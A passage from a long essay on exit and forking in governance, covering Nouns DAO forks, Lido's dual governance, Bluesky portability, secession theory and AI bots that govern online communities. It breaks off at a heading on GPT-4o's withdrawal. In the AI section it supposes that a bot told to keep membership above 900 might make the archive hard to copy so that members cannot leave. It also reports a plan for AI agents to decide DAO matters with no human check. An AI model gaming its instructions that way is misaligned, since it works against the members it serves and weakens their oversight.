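This is good evidence that a bloc existed, but weaker evidence of its members' motives. A trader waiting for a payout has the same reason to vote against spending as a member who thinks the DAO is wasting money, because each ether the DAO doesn't spend increases both their shares. The bloc became more active three months after the engineers first proposed ragequit, which fits either motive. Lloyd and colleagues studied only regular voters, some of whom left in later forks, so their figures don't cover the owners of all 472 Nouns.

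Profit and dissent are also hard to separate in principle as motives for leaving. Once members could get 35.5 ether from the treasury for a Noun that sold for 30 on the market, even a contented member could have profited by leaving and buying another Noun, at least until the price rose. But the low market price was partly a sign of dissent, since people would have paid more for a claim on the treasury if they had trusted the DAO to spend it well.

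*Economic DAO Governance* (2024) argues that if a DAO's tokens sell for less than its treasury is worth, closing it and returning the money can be the best outcome, because the owners may have better uses for it. On that view, arbitrage traders restrain a majority that wastes money. Whether this applies to Nouns depends on what the treasury was for. The owners were right to want their money back if it was an investment fund, but if it was a club whose members had given money for projects such as glasses and frogs, the traders took what other people had meant to give away.

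The fork protected those who left, but there is little sign that the prospect of a fork restrained the majority. The rule was only weeks old, so the majority had hardly any time to respond to it. The quarrel continued after the split. Blockworks' *Nouns DAO is forking again* reports that a second fork followed in October, after a proposal that would have forced the DAO to keep spending its treasury. A third came later.

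### How a payout attracts people who want to leave

*Repeated Auctions with Speculators* (Eschenbaum and Greber, 2025) models how a right to leave can attract people who join only to use it. In each round, ordinary bidders and a speculator compete for one new Noun. Ordinary bidders want to own it, while speculators want only their share of the treasury, which they can collect once they hold enough Nouns to force a fork.

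In one set of simulations, the DAO starts with ten Nouns and holds up to 30 auctions. Ordinary bidders value a Noun at anything between 0 and 1.

| Treasury per Noun at the start | Fork thresholds at which speculators can expect to force a fork |
|---|---|
| 0 or 0.5 | 10% |
| 1 | 10% to 30% |
| 1.5 or 2 | 10% to 40% |
| 2.5 | 10% to 50% |

(They tried thresholds of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%.)

Speculators can profit even when the treasury starts empty, because ordinary bidders win some of the auctions and their payments fill it. At the 20% threshold that Nouns used, speculation becomes profitable once the treasury holds about as much per Noun as the most any ordinary bidder would offer. The real DAO was in a similar position in early September, when its treasury held about 36.5 ether per Noun and the market price had recently been below 30.

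A higher threshold deters speculators but also makes leaving harder for a dissenting minority. A DAO can instead delay the payout or keep part of it, but both measures also penalise dissenters. Eschenbaum and Greber show that capping each member's payout at what she paid removes speculation altogether. Dissenters who paid at least their share of the treasury lose nothing under this cap, but those who paid less give up part of their share.

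Their last remedy is for the DAO to spend its money quickly, so that little is left when speculators have enough votes to leave. Kelly Werder, a member who stayed with the original DAO, similarly thought that it had not spent enough to keep the arbitrageurs away. The right to leave should make a majority more careful with money, but the threat of a raid gives the majority a reason to spend the money before anyone can take it.

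The model assumes that only speculators want to fork, so it cannot say how much protection each remedy would cost the dissenters.

### What Nouns planned instead

Nouns' developers later drew up a plan to replace forks with refunds. *From Forks to Streams* gives the example of a buyer who wins an auction for 10 ether. The DAO gets 2 at once, and the other 8 go into a separate contract that pays the DAO gradually over four years. If the buyer returns the Noun after one year, she gets back the 6 ether that the DAO has not yet received. A later version, *Updated spec for stream based minority protection*, set the period at 1,500 days.

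A buyer could never get back more than she had paid, which would end the arbitrage. She also wouldn't need 20% of the other owners to leave with her. Each departure would reduce the DAO's future income, and an unpopular majority would have less money to spend in the first place.

But the refund would shrink every day, so members would have less protection the longer they stayed. Owners of existing Nouns would get no refund at all. The developers attributed this to legal requirements, because the DAO was considering becoming a non-profit association under Wyoming law, which limits when such an association may pay its members. They gave the same reason for giving up forks, so the plan isn't evidence that they regarded the first fork as a failure.

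### Lido and the power to delay

Lido's rules protect people who have no vote. Lido pools ether from people who want to earn a validator's rewards without running a validator. In return, depositors receive a token called stETH, which represents their ether and can be sold or used as security for a loan. Holders of a different token, LDO, make the decisions, and they could approve a change that put the pooled ether at risk even if they had none in the pool.

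LDO holders voted in June 2025 on a system called dual governance, which gives stETH holders a way to object. A decision that LDO holders have approved normally waits three days before it takes effect, according to Lido's *Governance Stack*. stETH holders who oppose it can lock their tokens in a special contract.

| Share of all stETH locked | What happens |
|---|---|
| Less than 1% | The decision takes effect after the usual delay |
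| 1% | The delay becomes at least five days |
| Between 1% and 10% | The delay grows as people lock more |
| 10% | LDO holders' decisions stay blocked until everyone in the contract has withdrawn their ether |

If the pool held 8 million ether, holders of 80,000 could lengthen the delay and holders of 800,000 could block the decision. The longer delay matters because Ethereum limits how fast validators can leave, so a fixed three-day wait might be far too short if many people wanted their ether back.

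The contract also shows opponents how much support they have. A holder can lock her tokens in protest, watch the total rise, and take them back if LDO holders cancel the decision. If the total reaches 10%, she can no longer take them back, and everyone whose tokens are in the contract has to exit. Lido's *Participating in Dual Governance* warns that some of them will then wait 60 to 180 days for their ether.

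Lido earns a share of validators' rewards, so a mass withdrawal would cost it income. But the power to block decisions doesn't depend on LDO holders caring about that income. If they were trying to steal the ether, they wouldn't mind losing customers, but a block would still give those customers time to withdraw.

A hostile minority with a tenth of all stETH could use the same power to hold up useful changes for months, and would get its ether back afterwards. Meanwhile, people who have pledged their stETH as collateral for a loan can't easily lock it until they repay.

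An earlier proposal, *LDO+stETH dual governance (continuation)*, discussed letting each holder decide whether to accept new rules. This would be closer to a fork, since dissenters could keep the old ones. But stETH under the old rules might no longer be interchangeable with stETH under the new ones, and the token is popular largely because it is easy to trade.

Lido's *Dual Governance 101* explains the system through imagined disputes, such as an attempted takeover. A long period without a real dispute, like an absence of forks, would not show how much the system restrains LDO holders. If they withdrew a proposal as the locked share approached 10%, that would be better evidence of restraint.

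### Taking an account elsewhere

Members of a social network value their posts, their name and their followers, and usually have no treasury to divide. Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, runs on a set of open technical rules called the AT Protocol. One of the protocol's aims is "credible exit", meaning people should be able to leave Bluesky's servers without starting again.

Each account has a permanent identifier that doesn't depend on the server storing the account. A user who moves to another server can take her public posts, her likes and the list of people she follows. Her followers stay with her automatically because their accounts point to her identifier, not her old server. Direct messages are different because Bluesky handles them through a separate central service.

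Unlike the forum's 200 dissidents, she can move without persuading anyone else to come. But the server normally holds the cryptographic key that controls her identifier, so a hostile operator could refuse to let her go. She can protect herself by registering her own key and keeping a copy of her posts, but she has to do this before the quarrel starts, and most people won't.

Even after she moves her account, the company can also hide her in Bluesky's app, and followers who read posts there won't see her. A full alternative to Bluesky needs a service that collects posts from every server, another that arranges them into timelines, and people to moderate them. Blacksky, a project that began as a community for Black users, has built its own account servers, collection service and moderation. Most users still depend on Bluesky for nearly everything, including the directory that records where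 each account is. In 2025 the company announced plans to hand this directory to an independent organisation.

The threat to leave therefore restrains Bluesky only partly. The company can't stop people from taking their posts and followers elsewhere if they have prepared to move, but it can still make unpopular decisions about its app as long as most readers keep using it.

### Assets that lose their value on leaving

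Permission to take something when leaving a community is of little help if leaving makes it worthless. In *Farewell to Westphalia*, Hope and Ludlow (2025) imagine blockchain communities that take over much of the work of states. They want people to be able to leave these communities easily but admit that leaving would often be hard.

Suppose a member has saved 10,000 of the community's own coins, which shops inside accept at $1 each. She can take all 10,000 with her when she leaves, but they will be worthless if nobody outside wants them. She could sell them before she goes, but if many people leave at once, the price will fall just when they need the money. A new community might give her some of its own coins because of her record as a good member, but it doesn't have to.

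Members who leave a community can lose more than coins. A programmer whose clients all belong to the community may lose her business, especially if the community forbids them to deal with her. Hope and Ludlow also imagine young members of the Lakota, a Native American people, who have built their lives around an online Lakota community but come to think its policies are wrong. They could copy its software and start another, but too few people might join to keep the language and ceremonies alive.

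Hope and Ludlow also consider the community's side, since it may need long commitments from its members to govern well, or their assets as security for a loan. Suppose 100 people in a mutual insurance scheme each promise $100 towards a $10,000 medical bill that will fall on one of them. When the bill arrives, the other 99 would each save $100 by leaving, so the promise is worthless if they can leave without paying. The same is true of a pension scheme in which workers pay for today's pensioners and expect the next generation to pay for them. Bednar's argument for making federations hard to leave is similar, since members who can leave easily are difficult to hold to their promises.

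These cases justify making people honour debts they have already taken on, but not making them stay. The insurance group could let a member leave once she pays her share of this year's bills, and the pension scheme could let a departing member keep what she has earned so far. Enforcing even these debts is less fair to people who were born into a community or who joined because they had nowhere else to go. Hope and Ludlow conclude that a person who chooses the wrong community should not have to stay in it for life.

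A fixed lockup period is easier to defend than an open-ended one. If a member locks up $1,000 for two years to secure a community loan, she knows when she can have it back. But if the majority can later vote to extend the period, she also needs a right to leave before the extension takes effect.

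## Assemblies, majorities and single members

A vote to extend a lockup period binds every member, including those who voted against it. When members govern themselves, with no owner or maintainer, the losers of such a vote can threaten only the other members, who may not need them.

### When no group gains by leaving

Suppose three clubs, A, B and C, together run a website that earns $120,000 a year. Their delegates divide the money by majority vote, so any two clubs can outvote the third. A club that left alone would earn $20,000, and any two that left together would earn $70,000 between them.

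In game theory, the *core* is the set of outcomes from which no group gains by leaving. Giving each club $40,000 is in the core, because any two clubs get $80,000 by staying and would get only $70,000 by leaving.

A and B can use their votes to do better than this. If they take $50,000 each and leave C with $20,000, C gains nothing by leaving alone, and neither A nor B could earn more by leaving with C. But if they take $55,000 each and leave C with $10,000, C would do better by leaving alone. A and C could also gain by leaving together, since they get a total of $65,000 by staying and could earn $70,000. C is therefore protected partly because A or B could leave with it.

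Suppose it becomes easier to copy the website, so that any two clubs could earn $90,000 by leaving. The core is then empty. Each club belongs to two of the three possible pairs, so however the $120,000 is divided, the pairs' incomes add up to $240,000. At least one pair therefore gets $80,000 or less, and it could earn $90,000 by leaving.

The clubs could keep switching partners indefinitely. A and B leave together and take $45,000 each. C, which now earns only $20,000, offers A $55,000 to join it instead and keeps $35,000. B is then on its own and offers C $45,000. Yet the three clubs would earn more in total by staying together than under any of these splits.

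A modest cost of leaving would solve the problem. If moving cost a pair of clubs $10,000 a year, the pair would earn $80,000 by leaving, and an equal division would again be stable, as well as the only stable division. At a cost of $20,000, two clubs could again take $50,000 each at the third's expense. So making it harder to leave can hold a community together, but it also makes it easier for the majority to exploit the minority.

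### What a majority can take from a minority

The economists James Buchanan and Roger Faith applied this kind of reasoning to taxes in *Secession and the Limits of Taxation* (1987). They called secession "internal exit" because people who secede escape a government without moving. Rota Graziosi (2001) explains in *Une analyse économique de la sécession* that secession may be people's only way out if language, transport costs or the search for work keeps them from emigrating. Buchanan (1996) described both internal exit and external exit, or emigration, as constraints on political control over the individual.

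In its simplest form, the argument compares the tax a minority pays with the cost of governing itself. Suppose *n* people could secede, and a government of their own would cost them C a year in total. The majority can charge each of them a tax T without driving them out as long as

T ≤ C / n.

This is the limit on extraction described earlier, with the cost of a new government in place of the company that leavers lose.

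Suppose a majority of 800 sets the taxes in a country of 1,000 people, and a government costs $1 million a year however many people it serves. The other 200 could govern themselves for $5,000 each, so the majority can't charge them more than that. If the minority were 400 people, the limit would be $2,500.

The limit may be far from fair. If everyone shared the cost equally, each person would pay $1,000. At $5,000 each, the 200 pay for the entire government and the 800 pay nothing. The option to secede only stops the majority from also making a profit.

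Even that is not certain. *The Theory of 'Internal Exit', a comment on Buchanan and Faith (1987)* corrects an error in the original article, which neglected the effect of separation on markets and therefore on private incomes. If a new border reduced each seceder's income by *d*, the limit would become

T ≤ C / n + d.

With *d* at $2,000, the majority could charge each of the 200 up to $7,000. This would raise $1.4 million, enough to pay for the government and give each member of the majority $500. If independence opened better markets instead, *d* would be negative and the limit would fall.

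A majority that can take this much may still do better by sharing. *The Survival and Demise of the State* models a group in power that offers a minority a share of the surplus they produce together. If the minority is small enough and contributes little enough, some offer will always prevent conflict. Conflict can occur when the minority's size and contribution are mismatched. Redis had such a mismatch because it relied on a few outside programmers, though a company rather than a majority governed that project.

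### Threats made for advantage

Buchanan and Faith, according to Rota Graziosi, noticed that even members of a ruling coalition, who already get more from the government than they pay, can threaten to secede to get more.

Threats like these are central to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's case against a constitutional right to secede, in *Constitutionalism and Secession* (1991). If a region may leave whenever it likes, an argument about roads or taxes can turn into an argument about whether the country will survive. A region with valuable resources can demand favours it has no good claim to. Sunstein also worried that people would be less willing to commit to long-term projects with partners who might leave.

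Suppose three regions each pay $10 million towards a power station in one of them, and the station is worth $15 million to each. Each should gain $5 million. But once the station is running, the host region threatens to secede unless the other two pay another $10 million each. They have already spent their first $10 million, so they would rather pay again than lose electricity worth $15 million. If they expect this, they will never agree to build the station.

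The threat works because the regions paid for a power station, which can't be copied. If they had paid for software, the others could keep using it after one of them left. A majority can also raise its demands once a member has put in money that it can't get back, so a right to leave may even encourage investment. Arruñada and Garicano (2018), in *Blockchain*, argue that the ability to split protects a network's members from such demands, which economists call hold-up. They add that this ability makes coordination harder when the network needs to adapt, because each member decides separately whether to accept a change.

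### A regulated right to leave

The philosopher Daniel Weinstock argued in *Constitutionalizing the Right to Secede* (2001) that a constitution should include a right to secede, with a demanding procedure for using it. Separatist movements exist whether or not the law provides for them, and without a procedure, the two sides have to fight over how to decide on secession as well as whether it should happen. A procedure can also discourage casual threats to secede, since everyone knows how much support a region needs to leave.

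In the power station dispute, requiring 60% of a region's voters to approve secession would prevent its politicians from threatening it on their own authority. A second vote a year later would give the other regions time to find electricity elsewhere. But a high threshold can keep real dissenters from leaving, as in Nouns DAO, and a delay protects dissenters only if the majority can't carry out the disputed decision in the meantime.

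Exit payments address Sunstein's worry about joint investment more directly. If the region with the power station had to refund the other two before leaving, it would pay $20 million to keep something worth $15 million to it, so nobody would believe its threat to leave. Sam makes a similar case for charging individuals in *Emigration, Secession, and the Structure of International Taxation*, arguing that countries should sometimes be allowed to tax emigrants' worldwide income to offset the great costs that some patterns of migration impose on those countries.

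A payment can also make people who want to leave consider the harm to everyone else. In Rota Graziosi's model of a country with two regions, secession gives people a government closer to what they want but leaves fewer taxpayers to pay for it. He finds that secession is always inefficient when only one region wants it. That region's voters have no reason to consider the other region's losses unless they have to pay for them.

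The danger is that the majority will set the price of leaving. At an interest rate of 5%, a one-off charge of $60,000 per person is equivalent to $3,000 a year. Charging the minority of 200 this much to leave would therefore raise the limit on their taxes from $7,000 to $10,000 a year. The members need to agree on the payment, or on who will decide it, before a dispute arises.

Switzerland shows that an orderly procedure can work, at least on a small scale. In 1974 the Jura region voted to leave the canton of Bern and form its own canton. Its southern districts then voted to stay in Bern, and some communes along the new border could choose which canton to belong to, so a minority within the departing region also had a way out. Rota Graziosi notes that the creation of the Jura canton led to the recognition of a right of secession at this level in the constitution of 2000. The people of Jura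 remained Swiss, though, so they gave up much less than the founders of a new country would.

### Votes that the losers can refuse

An assembly's vote settles a dispute only if the losers accept it. In *Blockchain Governance*, Khan, Ahmad and colleagues (2020) separate a group's vote on a change to a blockchain from the wider community's later decision whether to move to the new version. Even a 90% vote in favour could therefore lead to a split if the voters were not typical of the network's users.

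Under majority rule, 60 people who care slightly will outvote 40 who care a great deal, and the 40 may leave. *Quadratic voting* might help by letting people cast extra votes on an issue at a rising price. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. People with strong feelings buy more votes, so a minority can win if it cares enough.

*Blockchain upgrades as a coordination game*, a 2018 paper by Barrera and Hurder, finds that neither method reliably prevents wasteful splits. Barrera and Hurder assume that quadratic voting selects whichever policy has the greater total value to users, and that users also benefit from belonging to a larger network.

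A small example shows how each method can fail. Suppose a network is worth 100 to each member if it has 100 members, 90 if it has 60, and 70 if it has 40. In each of two disputes, 60 members want one rule and 40 want another. Everyone gets a bonus from living under the rule they prefer.

| | Dispute over fees | Dispute over moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus to each of the 60 | 5 | 12 |
| Bonus to each of the 40 | 35 | 20 |
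| Result under majority rule | The 60 win, and the 40 leave | The 60 win, and everyone stays |
| Result under quadratic voting | The 40 win, and everyone stays | The 40 win, and the 60 leave |

In the dispute over fees, under majority rule, each of the 40 gets 100 by staying and 70 + 35 = 105 by leaving. They leave, and each of the 60 is left with 95. If the 60 had given way, they would have had 100 each and the 40 would have had 135 each.

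Quadratic voting avoids that split but causes another over moderation. The 40 members of the minority value their rule at 20 each, or 800 in total, while the 60 in the majority value theirs at 12 each, or 720 in total, so the minority's rule wins. The 60 then leave, because each gets 102 (90 + 12) by leaving and only 100 by staying. Each of the 40 is left with 90. If the 40 had given way, each of them would have had 100 and each of the 60 would have had 112.

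The winners could avoid both splits by giving way after the vote, if they knew how much the losers cared. But losers have good reason to exaggerate, so winners may not believe them until the losers have left.

Hurder says the voting method doesn't affect whether a community splits over a very small or very large change. Nobody leaves over a tiny change, and a huge one can divide people so deeply that they are better off apart. The voting method matters for changes between these extremes, but a community can't choose one to suit disputes it hasn't had yet. She suggests that designers also think about which proposals should reach a vote and how members communicate. Yiu (2021), in *An Overview of Forks and Coordination in Blockchain Development*, repeats the finding but concludes that communities should avoid changing how they make proposals, nearly the opposite of Hurder's advice.

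The choice of proposals matters partly because people can make proposals tactically. In an extension of the model by Lee and colleagues, users consider only one proposal out of several. Someone may then propose a fork he knows will fail, to reduce the chance that users consider a rival plan he likes even less. In a community with many failed proposals, fewer people may therefore want to leave than it seems.

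### Leaving one member behind

A single member has much less power than any of these groups. If she leaves the forum of 1,000, it loses $50 a year, and the board may not notice. The other 999 can move to a new site without her, which would affect her far more.

The prospect of being left behind could discourage members from letting others do all the work. Suppose ten people maintain a private database. Each does $100 worth of work a month, and each person's work is worth $30 to every member, so each gains $200 a month. If one stops working, her gain rises to $270 and everyone else's falls to $170. The other nine can copy the database and continue without her. They still gain $170 each, because she wasn't contributing anything, but she now gets nothing, when she would have kept gaining $200 a month by working.

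The threat works only if the nine can keep her out of the new project. If they publish everything under an open licence, she can keep using it. They also need a reason to move, since leaving her behind doesn't in itself make them better off. If moving costs each of them $20 and her use of the database costs each $5 a month, they recover the cost of moving in four months.

Leaving behind a member who does her share would cost more, because each of the nine would lose $30 a month. This gives a useful critic some protection, but shared money can weaken it. If the ten own $30,000 together and the nine can take all of it, each of them gains about $333 by excluding her, more than she contributes to any of them in 11 months.

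A club that expels a member usually has to tell her what she has done wrong and listen to her answer. If the other members fork the community and leave her behind, they avoid this because they haven't formally expelled her. She still belongs to the old community and can post there.

Whether this is fair depends on what she could have done about it. If the group published a rule about contributions, warned her, and offered to admit her to the new project on the same terms as everyone else, she could have kept her place by contributing. If the others planned the move in a private chat and she found out only when the old site went quiet, they expelled her without a hearing, even if they had good reason to be tired of her.

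Leaders can also use a fork to choose their followers. In 1893 William Lane founded New Australia, a settlement in Paraguay that Berg and Berg describe as an unsuccessful fork of Australia. Its members soon quarrelled over Lane's authority and his ban on alcohol. In 1894 he left with about 60 loyal followers and founded another colony, Cosme, while those who stayed behind had land to farm.

People who stay on the old chain after a blockchain splits may find it unusable. Lee and colleagues describe how the Ethereum Foundation added a "difficulty bomb" to Ethereum's software in 2015, which would slow transactions more and more after a year until the existing chain became useless. In their model, someone who wants a change has a reason to make the present arrangement worse first, so that more people will accept the new one. A dissenter who would have been content to stay on the old chain then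 has to follow the majority or give up.

The founders of a fork can also leave out one holder's coins while copying everyone else's, as Hive's founders did with Steemit's stake. A fairer rule would copy every member's account and balance by default. The majority could still exclude a member, but only by a separate vote, after giving its reasons and letting her reply.

### Recalling a delegate

Members who elect delegates can change a decision without leaving. Suppose the forum's 1,000 members elect 20 delegates, one for every 50 members, and a majority of those 50 can recall their delegate at any time. The delegates approve an increase in dues by 11 votes to 9. If 26 members in each of two constituencies recall a delegate who voted for the increase and elect an opponent of it, the assembly can reverse its decision. That takes 52 members, fewer than the 167 who would have to leave before the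 forum lost money on the increase.

Recalling delegates works only if the opponents live in constituencies whose delegates voted for the increase. Suppose 450 opponents make up all of nine constituencies, and their delegates all voted against it, so they have nobody to recall. They can try to persuade people in the other 11 constituencies, or they can threaten to leave, which should worry the assembly because their departure would cost it much more than the increase brings in. A threat to split off is therefore most useful to opponents who are numerous but concentrated, while those spread across many constituencies may get further by recalling delegates.

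When all 1,000 members vote on the dues themselves, even scattered opponents have no delegate to recall. They have to either win over enough of the majority to outvote the rest or leave.

However, the power of recall can make a split harder to avoid. A delegate who offers dissenters a compromise may anger supporters who would be glad to see the dissenters leave, and 26 of those supporters can remove her before the compromise has time to work. A fixed term of a year or two would protect her, but it would also let her ignore her constituents until the next election.

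## AI systems as governors

A delegate who fears recall has a selfish reason to listen to dissenters. An AI system doing the delegate's job would not have this reason, because it would have no seat to lose. Several people have proposed giving AI systems some or all of the work of governing a community, and a few organisations have begun to try this on a small scale.

### A governor that follows a written constitution

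Nathan Schneider, who co-wrote *Effective Voice*, used to think communities needed fixed software to escape the unchecked power of administrators. Members would combine ready-made modules, such as one for elections and another for choosing people at random, and the software would carry out the results. He explains in *Constitutional agents for online governance* why he reluctantly changed his mind. The software was hard to build, people found ways around the spirit of its rules, and complicated systems gave power back to technical experts.

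He now suggests giving each community a bot with an administrator's powers and a constitution, which the founders write in ordinary language. The bot works out how to apply the constitution with whatever tools the platform provides. The constitution can set exact rules, such as the vote needed to amend it, and describe the community's values for cases the rules don't cover. Members might be able to override the bot by a supermajority. A platform that hosts many communities might also impose its own constitution on all of them.

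Suppose the forum's constitution allows an increase in dues only if 60% of members agree, and requires the bot to be patient with newcomers. The bot only has to count votes to apply the first rule, so it should refuse an increase that 580 of the 1,000 members support. Applying the second takes judgement, and the bot might treat the same newcomer differently on different days, because the output of these systems varies even when the instructions don't.

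When a community splits, each side can have a bot to govern it, whereas a human maintainer can stay with only one side. The 200 dissidents could copy the constitution, rewrite the passages they dislike and give it to a new bot the same afternoon. This might fix a weakness that Frey and Schneider found in online forks, where the new site usually gives its founder the same unchecked powers as the old administrator. But Schneider's case doesn't rest on forking, and he presents the idea as promising but untested by communities.

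### Assemblies that can dismiss their AI provider

Garrido Merchán (2026), in *The Dignity-Centric Stack*, keeps people in charge and uses their power to leave as leverage against the companies that serve them. In his design, people join "data trusts", associations that look after their members' data and decide by assembly how others may use it. A company that wants to process the data makes a public promise to use it only as the trust allows and to keep records the trust can inspect. It also promises that no automated decision will affect a member without an explanation, a chance to contest it and a human review.

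If the company breaks its promise, the assembly ends the relationship and warns other trusts. Members can leave a trust with a complete copy of their data, and a trust can leave the wider federation and keep governing itself.

Suppose a company earns $10,000 a year from each of 20 trusts and could make an extra $50,000 a year by secretly selling their data. Losing only the trust that catches it would do little to deter the company. At least six trusts would have to leave before the company lost more than it gained. The other five would have to believe the first trust's report, and all six would need another company to go to.

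Garrido-Merchán's *Anarchist Automation* (2026) makes the second requirement a general rule. It describes a "Liberation Stack" of automated services in six layers, from energy to governance. It requires every layer to have at least two versions that can run independently, and no version may withhold the data, keys or hardware that someone needs to move to another. People must be able to change providers without losing what they have built up.

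*The Dignity-Centric Stack* is an argument about what institutions should look like. It presents its claims as numbered propositions with proofs, but Garrido Merchán says they are only philosophical arguments. His examples, such as cooperatives and federated social networks, show that people can run large systems together, but not that an assembly can discipline an AI provider by leaving it.

### AI delegates in use

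AI systems that govern are still rare. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classified 855 cryptocurrency projects that involve AI, using data that now run to 1 September 2026. Only ten described AI agents taking part in governance. Many others used the word "governance", but usually meant voting by the project's token holders. The count relies on how projects describe themselves, so some of the ten may have done little of what they describe, and it leaves out communities that have no token. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) finds that decentralised governance has yet to see real adoption in mainstream AI.

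One service is in use on Arbitrum, a layer-2 network whose token holders form a DAO. Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative* describes how anyone can create an AI agent that receives a small amount of voting power and votes according to its user's general preferences. The user can ask the agent for its reasons, change its preferences or override it.

In September 2024, the Arbitrum DAO lent Event Horizon the votes of 7 million tokens for a year to help more people take part. When Event Horizon later turned to AI agents, the DAO voted on whether to take those votes back. Areta wanted to cut the loan to 100,000 tokens because the agents were a departure from the loan's original purpose, Curia wanted to end it, and Ultra, in *Ultra Delegate Communication Thread*, voted to leave it unchanged. None of them had to threaten to leave Arbitrum. Members have less need to fork when they can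 vote to take power back from an AI delegate.

Other plans would give every member an AI delegate. According to MEXC News' *Near Foundation is working on an AI 'digital twin' for governance votes*, the foundation behind the Near blockchain was developing agents that would learn each member's preferences and vote accordingly. BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* reports a similar proposal from Ethereum's co-founder in February 2026.

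*QOC DAO* (2025) proposes a plan whose last stage lets AI agents make a DAO's decisions without any human check. An agent for each group of stakeholders scores a proposal against agreed criteria, and the combined score becomes the decision.

*DAO-AI* (2025) found that simulated AI votes matched the final result of real DAO proposals about 93% of the time. That figure alone is not strong evidence of good judgement, because a program that always voted yes would do just as well if 93% of proposals passed. It also doesn't show how an AI governor would treat a minority that was thinking of leaving. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that no current DAO limits the share of votes that AI agents may hold.

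### What a departure costs an AI governor

An AI system may lose nothing when members leave, so the threat of a fork can restrain it only through the company that operates it, its instructions, or the members' power to replace it.

A company that rents out governance bots may not mind a fork. If it supplies the forum's bot and the 200 dissidents leave, they will need a bot of their own, and the company could rent them one too.

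| How the company charges | Income before the split | Income if the leavers hire the same company | Income if they hire a competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 a year per community | $2,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| $4 a year per member | $4,000 | $4,000 | $3,200 |

If the supplier of a bot that governs a forum charges per community, a split can double its income and can't reduce it as long as the old forum survives. If the supplier charges per member, it loses money only when the members who leave choose a competitor. A community that wants its supplier to worry about departures should therefore pay per member and make sure that a competitor exists.

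Members could also write their concern into the bot's instructions, though this is easy to do badly. A bot instructed to keep membership above 900 could lower the dues, or it could make the archive hard to copy, which would make it harder to leave. An instruction to hold a vote whenever 100 members say they may leave would be safer, because making it harder to leave wouldn't help the bot comply.

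Replacing the AI system is the most direct threat. Some designs make it stop unless people renew their support. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Stanger, 2026) gives the example of a local historical society whose AI system has a three-year charter and retires if the board doesn't vote to renew it. Critics then don't have to build a majority for removal, although a board that renews the charter out of habit would not be much of a check.

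*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) describes a mechanism that ties an AI agent's computing power to the support of the people it affects. Supporters and opponents each contribute credits. The mechanism takes the square root of every contribution, adds up the roots on each side and squares the total, which favours many small contributions over one large one. Five supporters who give 4 credits each produce a score of 100, while one opponent who gives 36 produces a score of 36. If support exceeds opposition by enough, the agent receives a licence to use a certain amount of computing power for a limited time. The computer chip itself would enforce the licence.

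The formula has a consequence for anyone thinking of leaving. Suppose each of the forum's 1,000 members gives 1 credit in support of the bot, and then 200 turn against it.

| What the 200 do | Support | Opposition | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue to support the bot | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Leave | 640,000 | 0 | 640,000 |
| Stay and give 1 credit each against it | 640,000 | 40,000 | 600,000 |
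| Stay and give 16 credits each against it | 640,000 | 640,000 | 0 |

Critics reduce the bot's net support more by staying than by leaving. If they object first and then leave, its net support rises from 600,000 to 640,000. The formula therefore creates the problem Hirschman worried about when critics depart. The design would make the bot depend on its members' support, but mainly through voice.

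Chandra and colleagues offer a mathematical model and restrict it to agents whose mistakes people can reverse. They expect that companies might not adopt it unless a regulator required them to.

### The same model on both sides of a split

Dissidents who copy the constitution and change it may still end up with much the same governor, because many bots run on the same few underlying models, and each model has biases from its training. Schneider thinks a well-written constitution could compensate for a model's biases, but it can do so only for those that the people who wrote it have noticed.

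Suppose the constitution clearly settles 90 out of 100 disputes and leaves the other ten to the bot's judgement. If the dissidents left over the level of dues, they can resolve their complaint by writing a new rule. But if they left because they thought the bot was too hard on sarcasm, a new bot on the same model will probably judge their jokes the same way. They need to write a rule about sarcasm or choose another model. Until they do, those who stayed also have little reason to join them.

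The model's developer also sets rules for how it behaves. Schneider mentions the document of nearly 30,000 words with which Anthropic shapes the behaviour of its Claude models. A community's constitution is therefore added to one that its members did not write and can't amend. If a community and its fork use the same model, and the developer withdraws it and releases a new version, both get a different governor on the same day.

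Researchers don't yet know how much dissidents would gain from a fork whose AI governor had a new constitution but ran on the same model. They could test this fairly easily by giving the same 100 disputes to bots with different constitutions on one model, then to bots with one constitution on different models. If changing the constitution altered far more decisions than changing the model, a fork would give dissidents most of what they wanted.

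### What the leavers can take

A trained model consists of a large set of numbers called weights. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone with a suitable computer can run the model and keep using the same version for as long as they like. Others keep the weights private and rent out access.

| What a leaving group wants | With an open-weight model | With a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| The constitution | Can copy it | Can copy it |
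| The same model | Can copy it | Can rent it while the company allows |
| What the model learned from extra training on the community's records | Can copy it if the community holds the new weights | Usually stays with the company |
| The bot's notes and past decisions | Depends on who holds them | Depends on who holds them |
| Computing power | Has to buy or rent it | Pays for it as part of the rent |

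Publishing the weights solves only part of the problem, because the bot's notes may be just as important as the model. They record why it ruled as it did and what it promised to whom. Stanger observes that people can't move the context they build up with one company's AI system to a competitor, and argues that they should have a right to take it with them, as they can with a phone number. Applying this right to a community is harder, because the bot's notes may contain private messages and complaints from all 1,000 members, and the 800 who stay may not want the 200 who leave to have them.

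People who leave may also be unable to withdraw their contributions. Garrido Merchán's trusts have to delete a member's data when she leaves, but he concedes that this doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. The old community's bot could therefore keep using what it learned from the advice of people who left because of the bot.

Computing power has become less of an obstacle for small groups. Stanger reports that NVIDIA and Microsoft have announced a laptop chip that can run a model with 120 billion weights. Two hundred people could easily share the cost of such a machine. But she warns that the manufacturer may still control what an AI agent running on it can do.

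A large community that needs a data centre is in a weaker position. Garrido Merchán distinguishes between a supplier that donates equipment once and one that provides computing power month by month. The donor can't take the equipment back, but the monthly supplier can get its way without a single vote because everyone knows it could switch the service off. If four suppliers each provide a quarter of the computing power and others could replace them, the community can survive losing one. If one supplier provides nearly all of it, the right to leave is at its weakest because the community has nowhere else to go. He thinks chipmaking is currently so close to a monopoly that communities may be unable to find several replaceable suppliers of chips.

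### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

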